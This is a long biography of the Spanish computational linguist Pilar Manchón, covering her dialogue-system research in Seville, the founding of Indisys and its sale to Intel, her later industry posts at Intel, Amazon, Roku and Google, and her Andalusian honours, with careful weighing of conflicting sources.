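# Pilar Manchón: a professional biography

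## Education and early research on dialogue systems

Pilar Manchón Portillo, born in Seville in 1972, is a Spanish computational linguist and entrepreneur who has directed research strategy for artificial intelligence at Google since October 2019. Computational linguists study human language with computer models and build programs that process it. Before she moved to California, Manchón worked at the University of Seville on programs that converse with people and founded a company, Indisys, to sell them.

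Manchón started university in physics but had to stop because of a sports accident, she said in an interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara, *AI* (2025). She then went to England to study English and chose philology because she had always liked languages. *Decreto 59/2025, de 24 de febrero* (2025), a decree of the Junta de Andalucía, the Andalusian regional government, confirms that she has a degree in English philology from the University of Seville. She spent her final year in Ghent, Belgium, on a scholarship to study translation and interpreting. There she came across a program, which she described as very rudimentary, that let translators do part of their work by computer. She began to read about language technology, which led her to computational linguistics.

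She then went to the University of Edinburgh for a master's in cognitive science and natural language, during which she learned to program. Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation confirms that she held one of its fellowships there. Her master's thesis was on making synthesised (artificial) speech sound more natural. She then enrolled in a European doctoral programme, with a thesis on intelligence in multimodal dialogue systems, and went to Stanford University on a Fulbright scholarship. She told Ara that when she returned to Seville to finish the doctorate, she realised that her own research group's technology was "far superior" to what she had used in America. This is a founder's recollection in a machine-translated text, and no comparison of the two systems supports it, but it does explain why she then started a company with her thesis supervisor.

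None of these accounts dates her degrees or her stays abroad. The Org's *Pilar Manchón*, a business directory entry that she or an employer probably supplied, lists a "European PhD in Computational Linguistics" from Seville and graduate studies at Stanford and the MIT Sloan School of Management. It gives no title, year or supervisor for the thesis. The first firm dates in her academic career come from her conference papers, which run from 2005 to 2009 and give the University of Seville as her address. Since the Junta de Andalucía dates the founding of Indisys to 2003, she must have worked as a university researcher for several years while also being a company founder.

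Manchón worked in a group called Julietta, whose members came from the department of English philology. The earlier work of her colleague Gabriel Amores helps explain why philologists were working on a talking house, since it had moved from machine translation to dialogue systems before she joined. His profile in the university repository, idUS's *Perfil del autor*, lists papers on machine translation from the mid-1990s, then work on the analysis of spoken sentences, and by 2001 a study of dialogue management for machines in the home.

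### How a dialogue system of the 2000s worked

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to answer questions or carry out tasks. A doctoral thesis from Valencia, *Desarrollo y Evaluación de Diferentes Metodologías para la Gestión Automática del Diálogo* (Griol Barres, 2007), divided this work among five modules: speech recognition, language understanding, dialogue management, response generation and speech synthesis. The Seville group's system, MIMUS ("MultIModal, University of Seville"), had all five. The group built it for disabled users, who could control household devices by voice and by clicking on a screen, as part of TALK, a European Union-funded project. *A multimodal architecture for home control by disabled users* (Perez, Amores and Manchon, 2006) described the system's architecture, and *MIMUS* (Amores, Pérez and Manchón, 2007) updated the description for a live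 demonstration in Prague.

Speech recognition turns sound from the microphone into text and gives the text a confidence score. MIMUS used a commercial recogniser from Nuance.

Language understanding then converts the text into a structure that a program can act on. In an example from Amores and colleagues, MIMUS represented the words "switch on" as a form with labelled fields for the kind of move the speaker is making (a command), its specific type (switch on), and the two pieces of information that such a command needs, a location and a type of device. The form also held the time of the utterance, the channel it came through and the confidence score. The module needed a grammar for each language to recognise such commands. The group generated part of these grammars semi-automatically from an ontology, a formal description of the house, its rooms and its devices. MIMUS used the same ontology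 to draw its three-dimensional picture of the house, which kept the sentences it could understand consistent with the devices on the screen.

The dialogue manager in MIMUS selected the system's next action, and it could do only what someone had written a rule for. It kept a history of the conversation as a list of states, which the rules updated whenever a new move came in. The rule for "switch on" required a location and a device type. If the user said only "switch on", the manager would ask which device she meant. Once both values were filled in, the rule executed the action.

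Response generation determines what the system tells the user and in what form. In MIMUS, one component proposed several possible contents, a second selected the best, and a third split it into parts and sent each to the screen or the voice output. Amores and colleagues called this version a simple implementation of a more ambitious design. For speech synthesis, the last step, the group again used a commercial product, Loquendo.

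MIMUS could also change language mid-conversation without losing the conversation's history. *Dynamic language change in MIMUS* (Del Solar, Pérez and colleagues, 2007) described the switch between Spanish and English, while Amores and colleagues listed German as a third language. The forms probably made it easier to keep the history, since a stored command to switch on a lamp looks the same whichever language the user gave it in.

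### What a second channel adds

A multimodal system uses more than one channel of communication at once, such as speech with touch or images. *Multimodal Fusion as Communicative Acts during Human-Robot Interaction* describes a shift over two decades from speech-only systems to ones that also take in gestures, facial expressions and touch.

Suppose a user in a house with five lamps says "turn the light on" and taps the bedroom lamp on the floor plan. The speech gives the action and the type of device, and the tap identifies the lamp, so together they form a complete command. A system limited to speech would have to ask which lamp the user meant, and one limited to touch would need another button or menu to select the action.

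The hard part is recognising that the sentence and the tap belong together. MIMUS placed them in a pool as separate moves, each with its time and channel. Before asking the user a question, the dialogue manager waited for a set interval and checked the pool. If a second input had arrived within that interval, the manager treated the two as simultaneous or nearly so and analysed whether they were related. In the lamp example they are, because the tap supplies the missing location. The command then goes to the component that controls the physical devices, which passes the lamp's new state to the floor plan.

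Other researchers had combined speech and gesture earlier in the process, inside the grammar. Manchón, Pérez and Amores proposed a hybrid of the two methods in 2006, according to Amores and colleagues, who considered it an improvement on the method in MIMUS.

If the manager waited too briefly for further input, it could split one request into two, but waiting too long made the system sluggish and raised the risk of joining a sentence to an unrelated tap. The group used measurements of real users to decide how long it should wait, and Manchón Portillo, Solar Valdés and colleagues (2009) later summarised the results in *Modeling Multimodal Multitasking in a Smart House*. When people combined speech with a click, 91% of the clicks fell between 2.6 seconds before the start of the speech and 2.6 seconds after its end. Extending the interval to four seconds on either side raised the share only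 to 94%. To catch every click, the system would have had to wait five seconds after the user stopped talking, a long delay for a request such as turning on a light.

### The experiments with wheelchair users

Those timings came from "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which participants believe they are talking to a machine while a hidden person, the wizard, produces its responses. The method lets researchers observe how people would address a system before anyone has built it. The Seville group wanted such data in Spanish. Its design drew on Sharon Oviatt's earlier experiments on how people combine speech with a pen, and one aim was to test whether her findings held for Spanish.

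Twenty-one participants, aged 19 to 54, fitted the group's profile of wheelchair users with full movement of the upper body. Each sat alone in a laboratory fitted out as a smart house, with a microphone, a pen and a tablet computer that displayed the floor plan. They could control lights, a blind, a radio, a heater, an alarm, the front door, a security camera and a telephone, and see the real devices respond. Every task could be done by speech alone or on the screen alone, so participants chose whether and how to combine the two.

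The researchers described situations to participants instead of giving them orders they could simply repeat aloud. In one, the participant has come home from work and wants to read a book, but it is too dark. The first session had eleven simple tasks of this kind. The second had harder ones that required several actions, some under time pressure, including an urgent call from a fictional boss. The researchers then revealed the trick and trained the participants to act as wizards for other people, so they could compare what participants had said they would like from the system with what they did when they controlled it.

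The 2009 paper focused on multitasking. In one situation, the doorbell rang while a participant was talking on the telephone, and the screen offered a menu for the camera and the door. In situations like this, with two equally urgent tasks, 57% of the participants handled both at once, which would be twelve people out of 21. More of them did so afterwards, even when the pressure had eased. Those who handled the tasks together took an average of 73.26 seconds to finish both, compared with 59.85 seconds for those who took them one after the other. Both groups responded to their first task in about 1.2 seconds, so a slow start does not explain the difference.

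Manchón Portillo and colleagues concluded that whether a user speaks or uses the screen is a poor indication of which task the input belongs to, at least while users are still learning the dialogue system. They had expected people to use speech for the telephone call and the screen for the door, but 62% of the participants ended the spoken call through the on-screen menu, and 38% switched from the screen to speech in the door task. The practical effect was small in their data, because two inputs in different channels arrived almost together in only 5% of the multitasking cases. They warned that this share might rise as users became more skilled.

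The percentages are unreliable because there were so few participants. For example, the paper reports that only 8% of those who multitasked kept to their original channel, which is one person out of twelve. The group described the analysis as a search for trends. It was less careful when it suggested that a system should probably behave differently according to the user's gender and age. Its reason was that all the women, and more of the younger participants, were multitasking by the end.

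### Ambrosio

MIMUS had an animated head, Ambrosio, which stayed inactive until the user called it by name. Each user could choose a different name for it. The head moved its lips in time with the synthetic speech, expressed emotions, and could nod instead of speaking to acknowledge a command. Manchón, Ávila and colleagues presented the head in a poster, *AMBROSIO* (2007), at SemDial, a workshop on the semantics and pragmatics of dialogue, in Rovereto, Italy.

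Amores and colleagues concluded from the Wizard of Oz experiments that a human-like head would make people view the system more favourably and be more willing to use it, but they gave no figures. The experiments are also weak evidence for this because a person supplied the system's intelligence, and people may like the same face less when the program behind it mishears them. Manchón returned to the subject at Google, in research on how people come to trust machines that talk.

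By the time of the Prague demonstration in June 2007, nobody had formally evaluated MIMUS. The group could report that audiences liked Ambrosio, but it had no rates for completed tasks or correctly understood commands. Manchón, Pérez and colleagues (2007) did address testing at the Rovereto workshop, when Indisys was four years old. Their paper, *Semi-automated testing of real world applications in non-menu-based dialogue systems*, dealt with systems in which callers speak freely instead of choosing from a list of options. A tester can work through every branch of a menu by hand, but free speech has no such list of branches, and a company that sells this kind of system needs some way to find its faults before customers do.

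## Indisys: founding, clients and sale to Intel

Indisys, short for Intelligent Dialogue Systems, sold virtual assistants, dialogue systems that serve a company's customers by text or voice. Manchón told Ara that she started it with her thesis professor, using their research group's technology. The professor, unnamed in the interview, was probably Gabriel Amores, her co-author on the MIMUS papers. Sevilla Emprendedora's *Panorámica de empresas del ecosistema de innovación en Sevilla* (2024), a survey of local companies, lists Manchón and Amores as the founders, as does Zonebourse's *José Gabriel de Amores Carredano*, an entry in a French business database.

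*Intel Acquires Indisys For Universal Natural Language Recognition* (2013), an article on the technology news site SlashGear, lists a third founding member, the chief technology officer "William Perez". This is probably Guillermo Pérez, since William is the English form of Guillermo. If so, the three people who described the architecture of MIMUS in 2006 also founded Indisys.

The group was exploring uses outside the home before MIMUS. Casadomo's *Un grupo de investigación de la Universidad de Sevilla* (January 2003) reports that the group was adapting an earlier dialogue system to work as an automatic telephone operator and was considering cash machines as another use.

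### 2003 or 2005

Sources differ on when the company began. The decree of the Junta de Andalucía gives 2003, and Zonebourse dates Amores's posts as founder and director to 1 July of that year. The Bankinter foundation's biography of Manchón and Sevilla Emprendedora both give 2005, and FinSMEs' *Intelligent Dialogue Systems Closes US$5M Funding* (2012) gives May 2005. The May date probably came from Indisys, because short news items about funding are usually based on a company's press release.

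The founders may have set up the company in 2003 and started selling in 2005. That would fit with Chang (2012), who gave 2005 as the launch year in *CEO And Co-Founder Pilar Manchón Raises $5M For Indisys*. Manchón's own recollection supports the earlier date, since she told Ara that the company expanded abroad ten years after it started, around the time it met Intel. None of these sources cites a company-register entry or a university spin-off agreement, either of which could settle the date.

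### The product and its clients

According to *Inveready sells Indisys to Intel* (King, 2013), the company's products included virtual assistants for the web and mobile phones, as well as telephone and self-service systems. Zonebourse also lists a semantic search engine (which searches by the meaning of a query as well as its exact words), live chat, e-mail management, e-learning and tools for social networks. Live chat normally connects a customer to a human employee, so a client could presumably leave routine questions to the assistant and the rest to its staff.

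The assistants had a human appearance, as Ambrosio did in MIMUS. In *Intel Has Acquired Natural Language Processing Startup Indisys, Price “North” Of $26M*, published on the technology news site TechCrunch, Lunden (2013) quoted Indisys's statement that its assistant "converses fluently and with common sense in multiple languages". FinSMEs credited the product with "functional, social and emotional virtual intelligence". Neither article gave test results to support these descriptions.

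SlashGear tried Maya, the assistant on the company's home page, which appeared as a woman in a red shirt. Asked whether it worked for Intel, the assistant replied that it enjoyed its job, that the job took a lot of work, and that Intel Capital was a venture capital fund and one of the company's investors. The program had apparently recognised two subjects, work and Intel, and produced a prepared text on each without answering the question. Its information was also out of date, because Intel had already bought the company. This was only one exchange, on a subject far from the ones a bank or an insurer would have paid for.

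Three large Spanish companies used Indisys's systems, according to Lunden: the department-store group El Corte Inglés, the insurer Mapfre and the bank BBVA. King also named BBVA and Mapfre. Neither reporter said what the assistants did for each client, how many people used them or how often they had to transfer users to an employee. The companies probably used them for customer service, since Sevilla Emprendedora calls Indisys a pioneer in bringing this kind of technology to online customer service.

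Lunden reported that the aircraft maker Boeing used Indisys's technology in a project called Atlantis to create interfaces for controlling unmanned vehicles. This is closer to the smart house than to a bank's website, because the system has to turn the user's words into commands for a machine. MacSurfer, retelling the TechCrunch story, greatly overstated Lunden's report by writing that Boeing had used the technology to create unmanned aircraft.

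### Expansion and investment

In a decree conferring an honour on Manchón, the Junta de Andalucía states that Indisys expanded into the United Kingdom, Italy, the United States and Chile, and calls the company a market leader. Such praise is unsurprising in a decree of this kind, and the text gives no dates, clients or sales for any of the four countries.

News reports from late 2012 give a wider but vaguer picture. FinSMEs listed banks, telecommunications companies and retailers in Europe, Latin America, Oceania and the United States as customers. Chang mentioned that Indisys had "channel partners", companies that sell another firm's product to their own clients, in the same regions. Indisys had only about 20 employees when Intel bought it, so it probably reached many foreign customers through such partners rather than its own offices. It was still planning a US office; Manchón told Chang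 that the expansion would start with "establishing a presence in the US". She had spent part of that summer in Silicon Valley, at Singularity University, which runs courses on new technology.

Two investments in the autumn of 2012 were meant to pay for this expansion. On 24 September, Unquote, a private investment news service, reported the first, €600,000 from the Spanish venture capital firm Inveready. King wrote that the money was also for product development. It came from two Inveready funds, one of which normally invested €100,000 to €500,000 per company.

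The second was a $5 million round, which FinSMEs reported on 29 November. Intel's investment arm, Intel Capital, led the round, and Inveready also took part. Marcos Battisti, who ran Intel Capital in western Europe and Israel, told Global Venturing, a publication on corporate investment, that it was the fund's first investment in Spain. Ken Morse, an entrepreneur based in Boston and Barcelona, joined the Indisys board at the same time.

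Intel Capital bought 40% of the company, according to King, and SlashGear put its investment at €3.2 million. If both figures are right, the deal valued Indisys at about €8 million. At roughly $1.30 to the euro, an Intel Capital investment of €3.2 million would leave about €650,000 of the round for Inveready. That is so close to Inveready's September investment that the two reports may include some of the same money. Lunden gave the company's total funding as just over $6 million, while SlashGear, citing an earlier TechCrunch report, put it at around $7 million including grants.

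### The sale

Intel bought Indisys about six months later. A spokesperson said the company had signed the agreement on 31 May 2013 and that the deal had since closed, according to TechSpot's *Intel nabs startup Indisys to advance perceptual computing efforts*. Other outlets, including VentureBeat, gave 31 May as the closing date. SlashGear noted an August closing date from HemeroTek, a Spanish news site, which is possible if 31 May was only the signing date. The Junta de Andalucía describes Indisys as the first Spanish company Intel acquired. Mergr's *Intel Acquires Intelligent Dialogue Systems SL*, an entry in a database of company sales, lists no other Intel purchase in Spain, which supports this.

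Intel made no announcement at the time. The news came out through the Spanish press and a release from Inveready on 13 September, the same week as Intel's annual developer conference. According to the release, Manchón had already moved to Santa Clara, California, to work in Intel's research and development department. According to an updated version of Lunden's article, Inveready appeared to have taken the release down after TechCrunch published the story, and declined to comment. Intel then confirmed the purchase to several outlets and said that most Indisys staff had joined the company.

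Intel never published the price. MacSurfer quoted Intel as saying that "the value of the transaction is not material to Intel", which in financial reporting means the sum was too small to matter to investors. Mergr ranks the purchase 27th by size among the 29 Intel acquisitions with known prices.

The two most common figures, more than $26 million and €20 million, are about the same sum. Lunden reported a price "north" of €20 million and gave $26 million as the equivalent. This implies an exchange rate of $1.30 to the euro, close to the market rate in 2013:

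€20 million × 1.30 = $26 million

Mergr's figure of €20 million matches the press reports, except that it omits their "more than". This is weak confirmation, however, because many of the reports repeated TechCrunch, and VentureBeat noted that TechCrunch's sources were anonymous.

SlashGear gave a higher range of $30 million to $35 million, which it traced through the technology site GigaOM to HemeroTek. At the same exchange rate, this is about €23 million to €27 million. Sevilla Emprendedora's figure of more than €25 million falls in that range. A price slightly above €25 million would fit all of these reports except Mergr's flat €20 million, but none of them cites a contract or company accounts.

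Even the lowest figure would be two and a half times the company's apparent €8 million valuation in the November round. It is unclear from the reports whether the price covered all of Indisys or only the shares that Intel Capital did not yet own. If the whole company was valued at €20 million and Intel Capital still held 40%, the other shareholders would have received about €12 million between them.

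A speaker biography from Americas Society/Council of the Americas, which hosts events on business and politics in the Americas, wrongly states in both English and Spanish that the financial ratings company Standard & Poor's acquired Intelligent Dialogue Systems. Intel confirmed in 2013 that it was the buyer.

### Why Intel wanted the company

When Intel Capital invested in 2012, its investment director Erik Jorgensen told Global Venturing that natural-language dialogue would "play an increasingly important role" in how people communicate with their devices. Ignacio Fonts, head of Inveready, said Indisys was "much more than a virtual assistant company" and that its dialogue technology would make speech interfaces more flexible. Both had just invested in Indisys and had reason to praise it, but they described a use well beyond customer service on a bank's website.

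After the purchase, Intel praised the company's background in computational linguistics, artificial intelligence, cognitive science and machine learning, but would not disclose "any details about how Intel might use the Indisys technologies", as quoted in Fudzilla's *Intel buys some extra intelligence* (2013).

Reporters therefore had to infer the motive from Intel's other activities. Lunden linked the purchase to "perceptual computing", Intel's name for technology that lets people control a computer by gesture, touch and voice. In April 2013 Intel had started a $100 million fund to invest in this technology, and in July news broke that it had bought Omek, an Israeli maker of gesture-based interfaces, reportedly for about $40 million. Intel Capital had invested in Omek too before the acquisition. Engadget's *Intel reportedly acquires Indisys, gets an edge in natural language recognition*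 pointed to Intel's growing interest in wearable devices, which often have little room for a keyboard or a large screen.

Lunden and Engadget also suggested that Indisys would free Intel from licensing voice technology from companies such as Nuance, but this is doubtful for speech recognition. MIMUS had relied on Nuance's recogniser, and the group had worked mainly on language understanding and dialogue management. FinSMEs likewise described the commercial product as natural language and dialogue management. Unless Indisys had since built its own recogniser, Intel would still have needed one from another source.

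Manchón gave a more specific reason in her 2025 interview with Ara. She said Intel was about to launch its own phone and wanted to turn Indisys's technology into its equivalent of Siri, the voice assistant that Apple had put on the iPhone in 2011. Intel never launched the phone. None of the 2013 reports mentions such a plan, and Intel refused to discuss its intentions. Manchón was recalling the deal twelve years later, but as Indisys's chief executive she was well placed to know what Intel wanted. A planned phone would also fit Jorgensen's remark about devices and explain why a chipmaker wanted a whole team of dialogue specialists when it could have licensed their software.

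## Executive posts at Intel, Amazon, Roku and Google

Manchón joined Intel's staff in California in 2013. By her account, Intel had bought Indisys for a phone. Intel never launched that phone, and her one documented piece of work at the company concerns household devices. According to a profile by the Universidad Internacional de Andalucía, which she advises, she led teams at Intel and later at Amazon, Roku and Google. Neither this profile nor the decree of the Junta de Andalucía gives her title at Intel.

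### A patent for household devices

Patent Leaderboard's *Maria Pilar Manchon Portillo*, a page in an index of US inventors, lists one patent under her full name, Intel's US patent 11257490. The United States granted it on 22 February 2022, when she was already at Google, but the international application dates from 1 April 2016. A Korean version by De Amores Carredano, Gonzalez Marti and colleagues (2023) names all seven inventors, including Gabriel Amores and Guillermo Pérez, her co-authors on MIMUS. Pérez's name on an Intel patent makes it more likely that he was the "William Perez" whom SlashGear listed as a founder of Indisys.

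The patent, *Device identification through dialog*, addresses the difficulty of registering new devices in a home. People keep adding devices, and they usually have to register each one through an app or a web page, which some users find confusing or frustrating, according to the inventors. MIMUS did not have this problem because it worked from a formal description of the house, in which every lamp already had a name and a place.

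In their design, every device has a label and a description. The label is a unique identifier, such as a network address, that the device can supply when it joins the home network. The description is what a person calls the device, for example "lamp by the second kitchen window". A new lamp has only a label, so the system can switch it on but cannot match a person's words to it.

If the owner asks for the lamp by the second kitchen window and no device has that description, the system works out from the command that the owner wants a lamp, picks a likely one and switches it on. If the owner confirms the choice, the system stores a description based on the wording of the command so that it can recognise the lamp next time. If the guess was wrong, it switches on another lamp that has no description yet. The patent's first claim, which defines what Intel can stop others from copying, covers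 the steps up to and including this second guess.

The system described in the patent can continue the search by asking the owner for more information, looking for the device with the most similar description, trying others in the same part of the house, or asking the owner to switch the lamp on and off by hand. It repeats this step until it finds the right device.

A similar exchange can show whether a newly detected device belongs to the user. The system asks the user to change the device's state, for example by switching it off, and disconnects from the device if this fails. With a heart-rate monitor, it might ask the wearer to jump.

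Patents describe designs and need not include test results, so this one doesn't show how often the system would guess correctly or whether Intel ever sold it. Trial and error does little harm when the system switches on the wrong lamp, but it could do more with a heater or a front door, both of which the smart house in Seville also had.

A speaker biography from 4YFN, a start-up event in Barcelona, credits Manchón with "several patents". These might be versions of this one invention in different countries, or she may have others under a shorter form of her name.

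### Amazon and Roku

She moved from Intel to Amazon as director of cognitive interfaces, according to the Junta de Andalucía. The Org gives the same title, but neither source names her unit or describes a project. The title suggests work on how people communicate with machines. Her interview with Ara mentions Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, only as a product that did not yet speak Catalan, so it does not show that she worked on the Alexa team.

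She then joined Roku, which makes streaming and television devices, as vice president of engineering for conversational AI. The title comes from The Org, and again there is no account of what she built. She told Ara she stayed a year and a half. If she went straight from Roku to Google in October 2019, she joined Roku around April 2018, which leaves a little under five years for Intel and Amazon together.

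### The post at Google

Manchón's title at Google varies by source. The Org and 4YFN call her a senior director of engineering and AI research strategy, while the Bankinter foundation leaves out engineering. LanguaTalk's *Las entrevistas de Aimar*, a listing for a Spanish interview podcast, places her at Google Research. Briefly's *Pilar Manchon, director at Google AI*, a summary of an interview in the newspaper El País, places her at Google AI, a name Google has also used for its research division. These are probably versions of one title, since all include "senior director" and research strategy.

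The latest evidence for the title predates late 2026. El País gave her age as 53, which dates its interview to 2025 or 2026. The Bankinter foundation's undated profile was still online in May 2026, but organisations often leave old profiles unchanged, so this does not prove she held the post then.

A head of research strategy typically decides which problems get staff and computing time, how long to wait for results, and which products might use them. The Universidad Internacional de Andalucía describes Manchón's field as applied research on conversational systems. Her 4YFN biography says she "architects moonshots in Conversational AI", meaning very ambitious projects that may well fail. She told Ara that she mainly does applied research with different product areas at Google. Some versions of her title include the word "engineering", which suggests that she also manages the people who build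 the systems.

Yossi Matias, a vice president, heads Google Research. In *Google Research 2025*, Matias (2025) described the division's work as ranging from curiosity-driven research to applied projects that affect products sooner. INSEAD's biography, *Yossi Matias*, calls him the division's general manager. James Manyika, whom Scientific American identifies as senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society, ranks above Matias.

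At large American technology companies, a senior director normally ranks just below a vice president. Manchón would therefore be at least one level below Matias and two below Manyika, but it is not public whether she reports directly to Matias. The Org's organisation chart for Google does not include her.

Manchón is one of the senior managers in a research division, and Google's Gemini models come mainly from a separate organisation, Google DeepMind. Press descriptions can make her post sound larger than it is. The El País interview, as Briefly quotes it, puts her "at the helm" of one of humanity's most transformative tools.

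### Evidence for her research at Google

Most of what is public about Manchón's research at Google comes from her own descriptions. 4YFN's biography credits her with dozens of papers, but the newest one in the computer science bibliography dblp, under *Pilar Manchón Portillo*, dates from 2010, nine years before she joined Google. It is about aggregation, or combining several facts into one sentence, in a household dialogue system. An example is "the lamps in the kitchen and the hall are on". Another database, CSAuthors, lists at least 11 papers from 2002 to 2010 in its entry *Pilar Manchón Portillo*.

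Both databases give her affiliation as the University of Seville, and they could have missed later work under another form of her name. Senior managers also often direct research without putting their names on the papers. She may therefore have done research at Google despite the gap, but nobody can check her part in it against published results. Work by other Google researchers can illustrate what some of her subjects involve.

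### Trust and voice interfaces

Manchón told Ara that she has run projects on how trust develops between a person and an "intelligent entity" that can talk. Someone who gets the right opening hours from an assistant ten times may stop checking its answers, and then accept a wrong answer about a medicine dose. Another person may catch one early mistake and then ignore the assistant even when it is right. Research on trust usually aims to prevent both errors, so that people rely on a machine only as far as it is reliable.

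One study of this kind appears on Google Research's staff profile of Joe Moran, though nothing connects it with Manchón. It involved 1,530 English-speaking adults in the United States, in four age groups, the youngest aged 18 to 26 and the oldest 58 to 78. The researchers varied how human a simulated language model seemed, and examined how far participants attributed human qualities to it and how they adjusted their trust in it.

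The Seville group had raised a similar question about Ambrosio, the animated head in MIMUS, but its conclusion concerned people's willingness to use the system. Willingness differs from trust because people may enjoy talking to an assistant whose answers they would never act on.

Manchón said that the research on trust contributes to voice interfaces. She wants these to be more natural, so that, for example, a user who says "set a timer for ten, no, fifteen minutes" gets fifteen minutes without starting again. Trust is a particular problem in speech because a listener cannot glance at the source of an answer, as a reader can with a link on a web page.

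### Predicting the right software function

4YFN's biography also lists "API prediction" among her subjects. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of functions that one program makes available to others. If a user asks for two cinema tickets on Friday evening, the assistant has to predict which function to call, perhaps a search for showtimes, and fill in the film, place and date.

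MIMUS did the same job with hand-written rules. *TicketTalk* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2020), a Google paper from about a year after Manchón arrived, used the newer method of training a model on examples. She was not one of its four authors.

They collected 23,789 annotated conversations about buying cinema tickets and used them to train a neural network pretrained on other text. The network produced both the replies to the customer and the API calls, so it did the work that MIMUS had divided among separate modules for language understanding, dialogue management and response generation.

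After training on 10,000 of the conversations, the model gave replies that human raters judged to make sense 86.5% of the time, almost the same as for replies written by people. The raters judged 93.9% of its API calls correct, a better score than the human annotators' own labels received. This is a strong result for one narrow task, but errors add up when a task needs several calls. If a booking took five, and errors occurred independently, the chance of getting all five right would be:

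0.939⁵ ≈ 0.73

About one in four bookings would then contain a wrong call, which the system would have to detect and correct before charging the customer.

Byrne and colleagues also measured how both scores improved as they increased the training data from 5,000 conversations to 21,000. Such measurements are useful for research strategy because they help managers decide when more annotated conversations would no longer be worth the price.

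### Translation, factuality and human values

Manchón also talked to Ara about translation with generative AI. She explained that a model that has already learned to translate between some languages can learn another from very little data. This makes the method useful for many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, which have far fewer texts to train on than English or Spanish.

She described factuality and alignment with human values as more recent parts of her work. Factuality is the degree to which a language model's statements are true. A model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, sometimes because its training data contained the error. For example, a model trained on the speaker biography that names Standard & Poor's as the buyer of Indisys could repeat that mistake when asked about the sale. A common remedy is to have the model look up documents before it answers,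 but this would not help if it found the same biography and had no way to judge that Intel's confirmation of the purchase is better evidence.

A model is aligned with human values if it behaves in ways that people consider right, which requires more than making true statements. If a user asks for a letter that will frighten an elderly relative into changing a will, an aligned model should refuse, even though every sentence in the letter could be accurate. People often disagree about harder cases, so developers have to decide whose values a model should follow before they can test whether it follows them. Manchón did not tell Ara how her teams make that decision or how they measure progress.

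## Honours, advisory posts and public statements

On 24 February 2025 the Andalusian regional government, the Junta de Andalucía, named Manchón Hija Predilecta de Andalucía ("Favourite Daughter of Andalusia"), the highest honour it confers. A 2019 decree allows the Junta to give the title to people, groups or organisations for exceptional services that benefit Andalusia. The regional president, Juan Manuel Moreno Bonilla, proposed her, his cabinet considered the proposal, and he signed the decree naming her the same day. The official gazette published it on 27 February, the day before Andalusia Day, the regional holiday. The source for her other named honours is a speaker biography.

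The government gives few of these titles. The following year's programme, Junta de Andalucía's *Día de Andalucía 2026* (2026), lists two recipients, the singer Manuel Carrasco and the actress Paz Vega. It also lists fifteen Medals of Andalusia, a lower distinction, awarded in fields such as sport, business and research.

Most of the reasons for choosing Manchón concern her career. The government called her a world reference in artificial intelligence and cited the founding, expansion and sale of Indisys, her posts at Amazon and Google, her advisory work and her appearances as a motivational speaker. The decree does not mention any publication, patent or research result. It also does not explain how her work benefited Andalusia, although the 2019 rules make that the purpose of the title. It omits the fact that Indisys grew out of research at a public university in Seville, which would have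 been the obvious argument.

Part of the decree closely matches an undated biography from the Universidad Internacional de Andalucía. Both describe Manchón as an adviser to artificial intelligence companies, universities, non-governmental organisations and venture capital firms, in that order, then mention her seat on a Spanish government council, and then unnamed awards for leadership, entrepreneurship and her impact on the Latino and Hispanic community. Either one text was based on the other or both were based on a third, probably a biography that she or an employer supplied. The decree proves that she holds the Andalusian title, but because of this overlap it adds little independent evidence for the posts and awards it lists.

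### "Beloved Daughter of Seville"

The speaker biography from 4YFN, the Barcelona start-up event, credits her with a different title, "Beloved Daughter of Seville", from her city of birth. Seville reserves such a title, Hija Predilecta de Sevilla, for people born there. In Ayuntamiento de Sevilla's *Orden del día de la sesión extraordinaria del Ayuntamiento Pleno* (2022), the agenda for a city council session, the mayor described the title as the highest distinction the city can give a woman born there.

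The mayor's proposals also appear in the council's agendas for 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. El Rinconcillo (2020), a local website, reported the names for 2020. Manchón is not among those proposed for the title in any of these six years:

| Year | Proposed as Hijo or Hija Predilecta de Sevilla |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Alfonso Guerra, former deputy prime minister; Angelita Yruela, singer |
| 2022 | María Galiana, actress; Manuela Carrasco, flamenco dancer |
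| 2023 | Paz Vega, actress |
| 2024 | Antonio Burgos, journalist |
| 2025 | Ramón Ybarra Valdenebro, tour-bus entrepreneur |
| 2026 | Luis Gordillo, painter; Morante de la Puebla, bullfighter |

She could have received the title in 2021 or before 2020. The biography may instead mean the Andalusian title, whose Spanish wording is the same except for the place name. The biography does not mention the Andalusian honour, which is a strange omission if its writer knew of both. The decree does not mention a title from the city.

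If the biography dates from before February 2025, it cannot refer to the Andalusian title, which Manchón did not yet have. Its claim of "more than 25 years" in the field suggests that it is later than AS/COA's *Pilar Manchon*, which says "over 22 years" and names the wrong buyer for Indisys, but neither text is dated. One person can also receive both titles, as Paz Vega did from the city in 2023 and the region in 2026. Seville awards more medals than titles each year, and a careless translation could have turned a medal into the higher title. Without an entry from the city's register of honours, the question remains open.

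### Other awards and rankings

4YFN's biography also lists a "First Alumni Honorary Award" from Manchón's alma mater, without a year. The university is probably Seville, where she earned her first degree and doctorate, but she also studied at Edinburgh. "First" could mean that she was the first person to receive the award or that it was the first of several.

The same biography places her among the 100 most influential Hispanic technology leaders in the United States and the 100 most influential technology leaders in Spain and Latin America. It gives no publisher, year or selection method for either list. The American list resembles the HITEC 100, published annually by an association of Hispanic technology executives, but the biography does not use that name. Such lists usually reflect seniority and visibility, and are weak evidence of research quality.

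According to 4YFN, institutions in the United States, Spain and Latin America, and at the United Nations, have also recognised her work. None of the biographies names a United Nations award.

### Advisory councils and boards

The decree, the Universidad Internacional de Andalucía's biography and the 4YFN biography all list Manchón as a member of the Spanish government's artificial intelligence council. The name varies between "council of experts" and "advisory council", but all three connect it with Spain's AI strategy. The government set up an advisory council of outside specialists in 2020 and published its national strategy that December. If this is the same council, Manchón was already at Google when she joined. The government would have gained an adviser with industry experience, but one whose employer had a commercial interest in the policies under discussion.

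None of the three sources gives dates for her membership, so it is unclear whether she still holds the seat. Two of the texts also match closely, so the agreement among all three is weaker evidence than it seems.

Only 4YFN's biography mentions a second seat, on the Andalusian government's AI strategy council. The Andalusian government would have known about the appointment, yet its decree in her honour mentions the Spanish council but not the Andalusian one. She may have joined after February 2025, or the decree's drafters may have relied on an older biography. Judging by its name, the council advises the regional government on AI strategy, but the biography does not describe its work or Manchón's part in it.

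Her place on the advisory committee of the Universidad Internacional de Andalucía is more certain, because the university itself published her biography under the committee's name. The biography gives no starting date.

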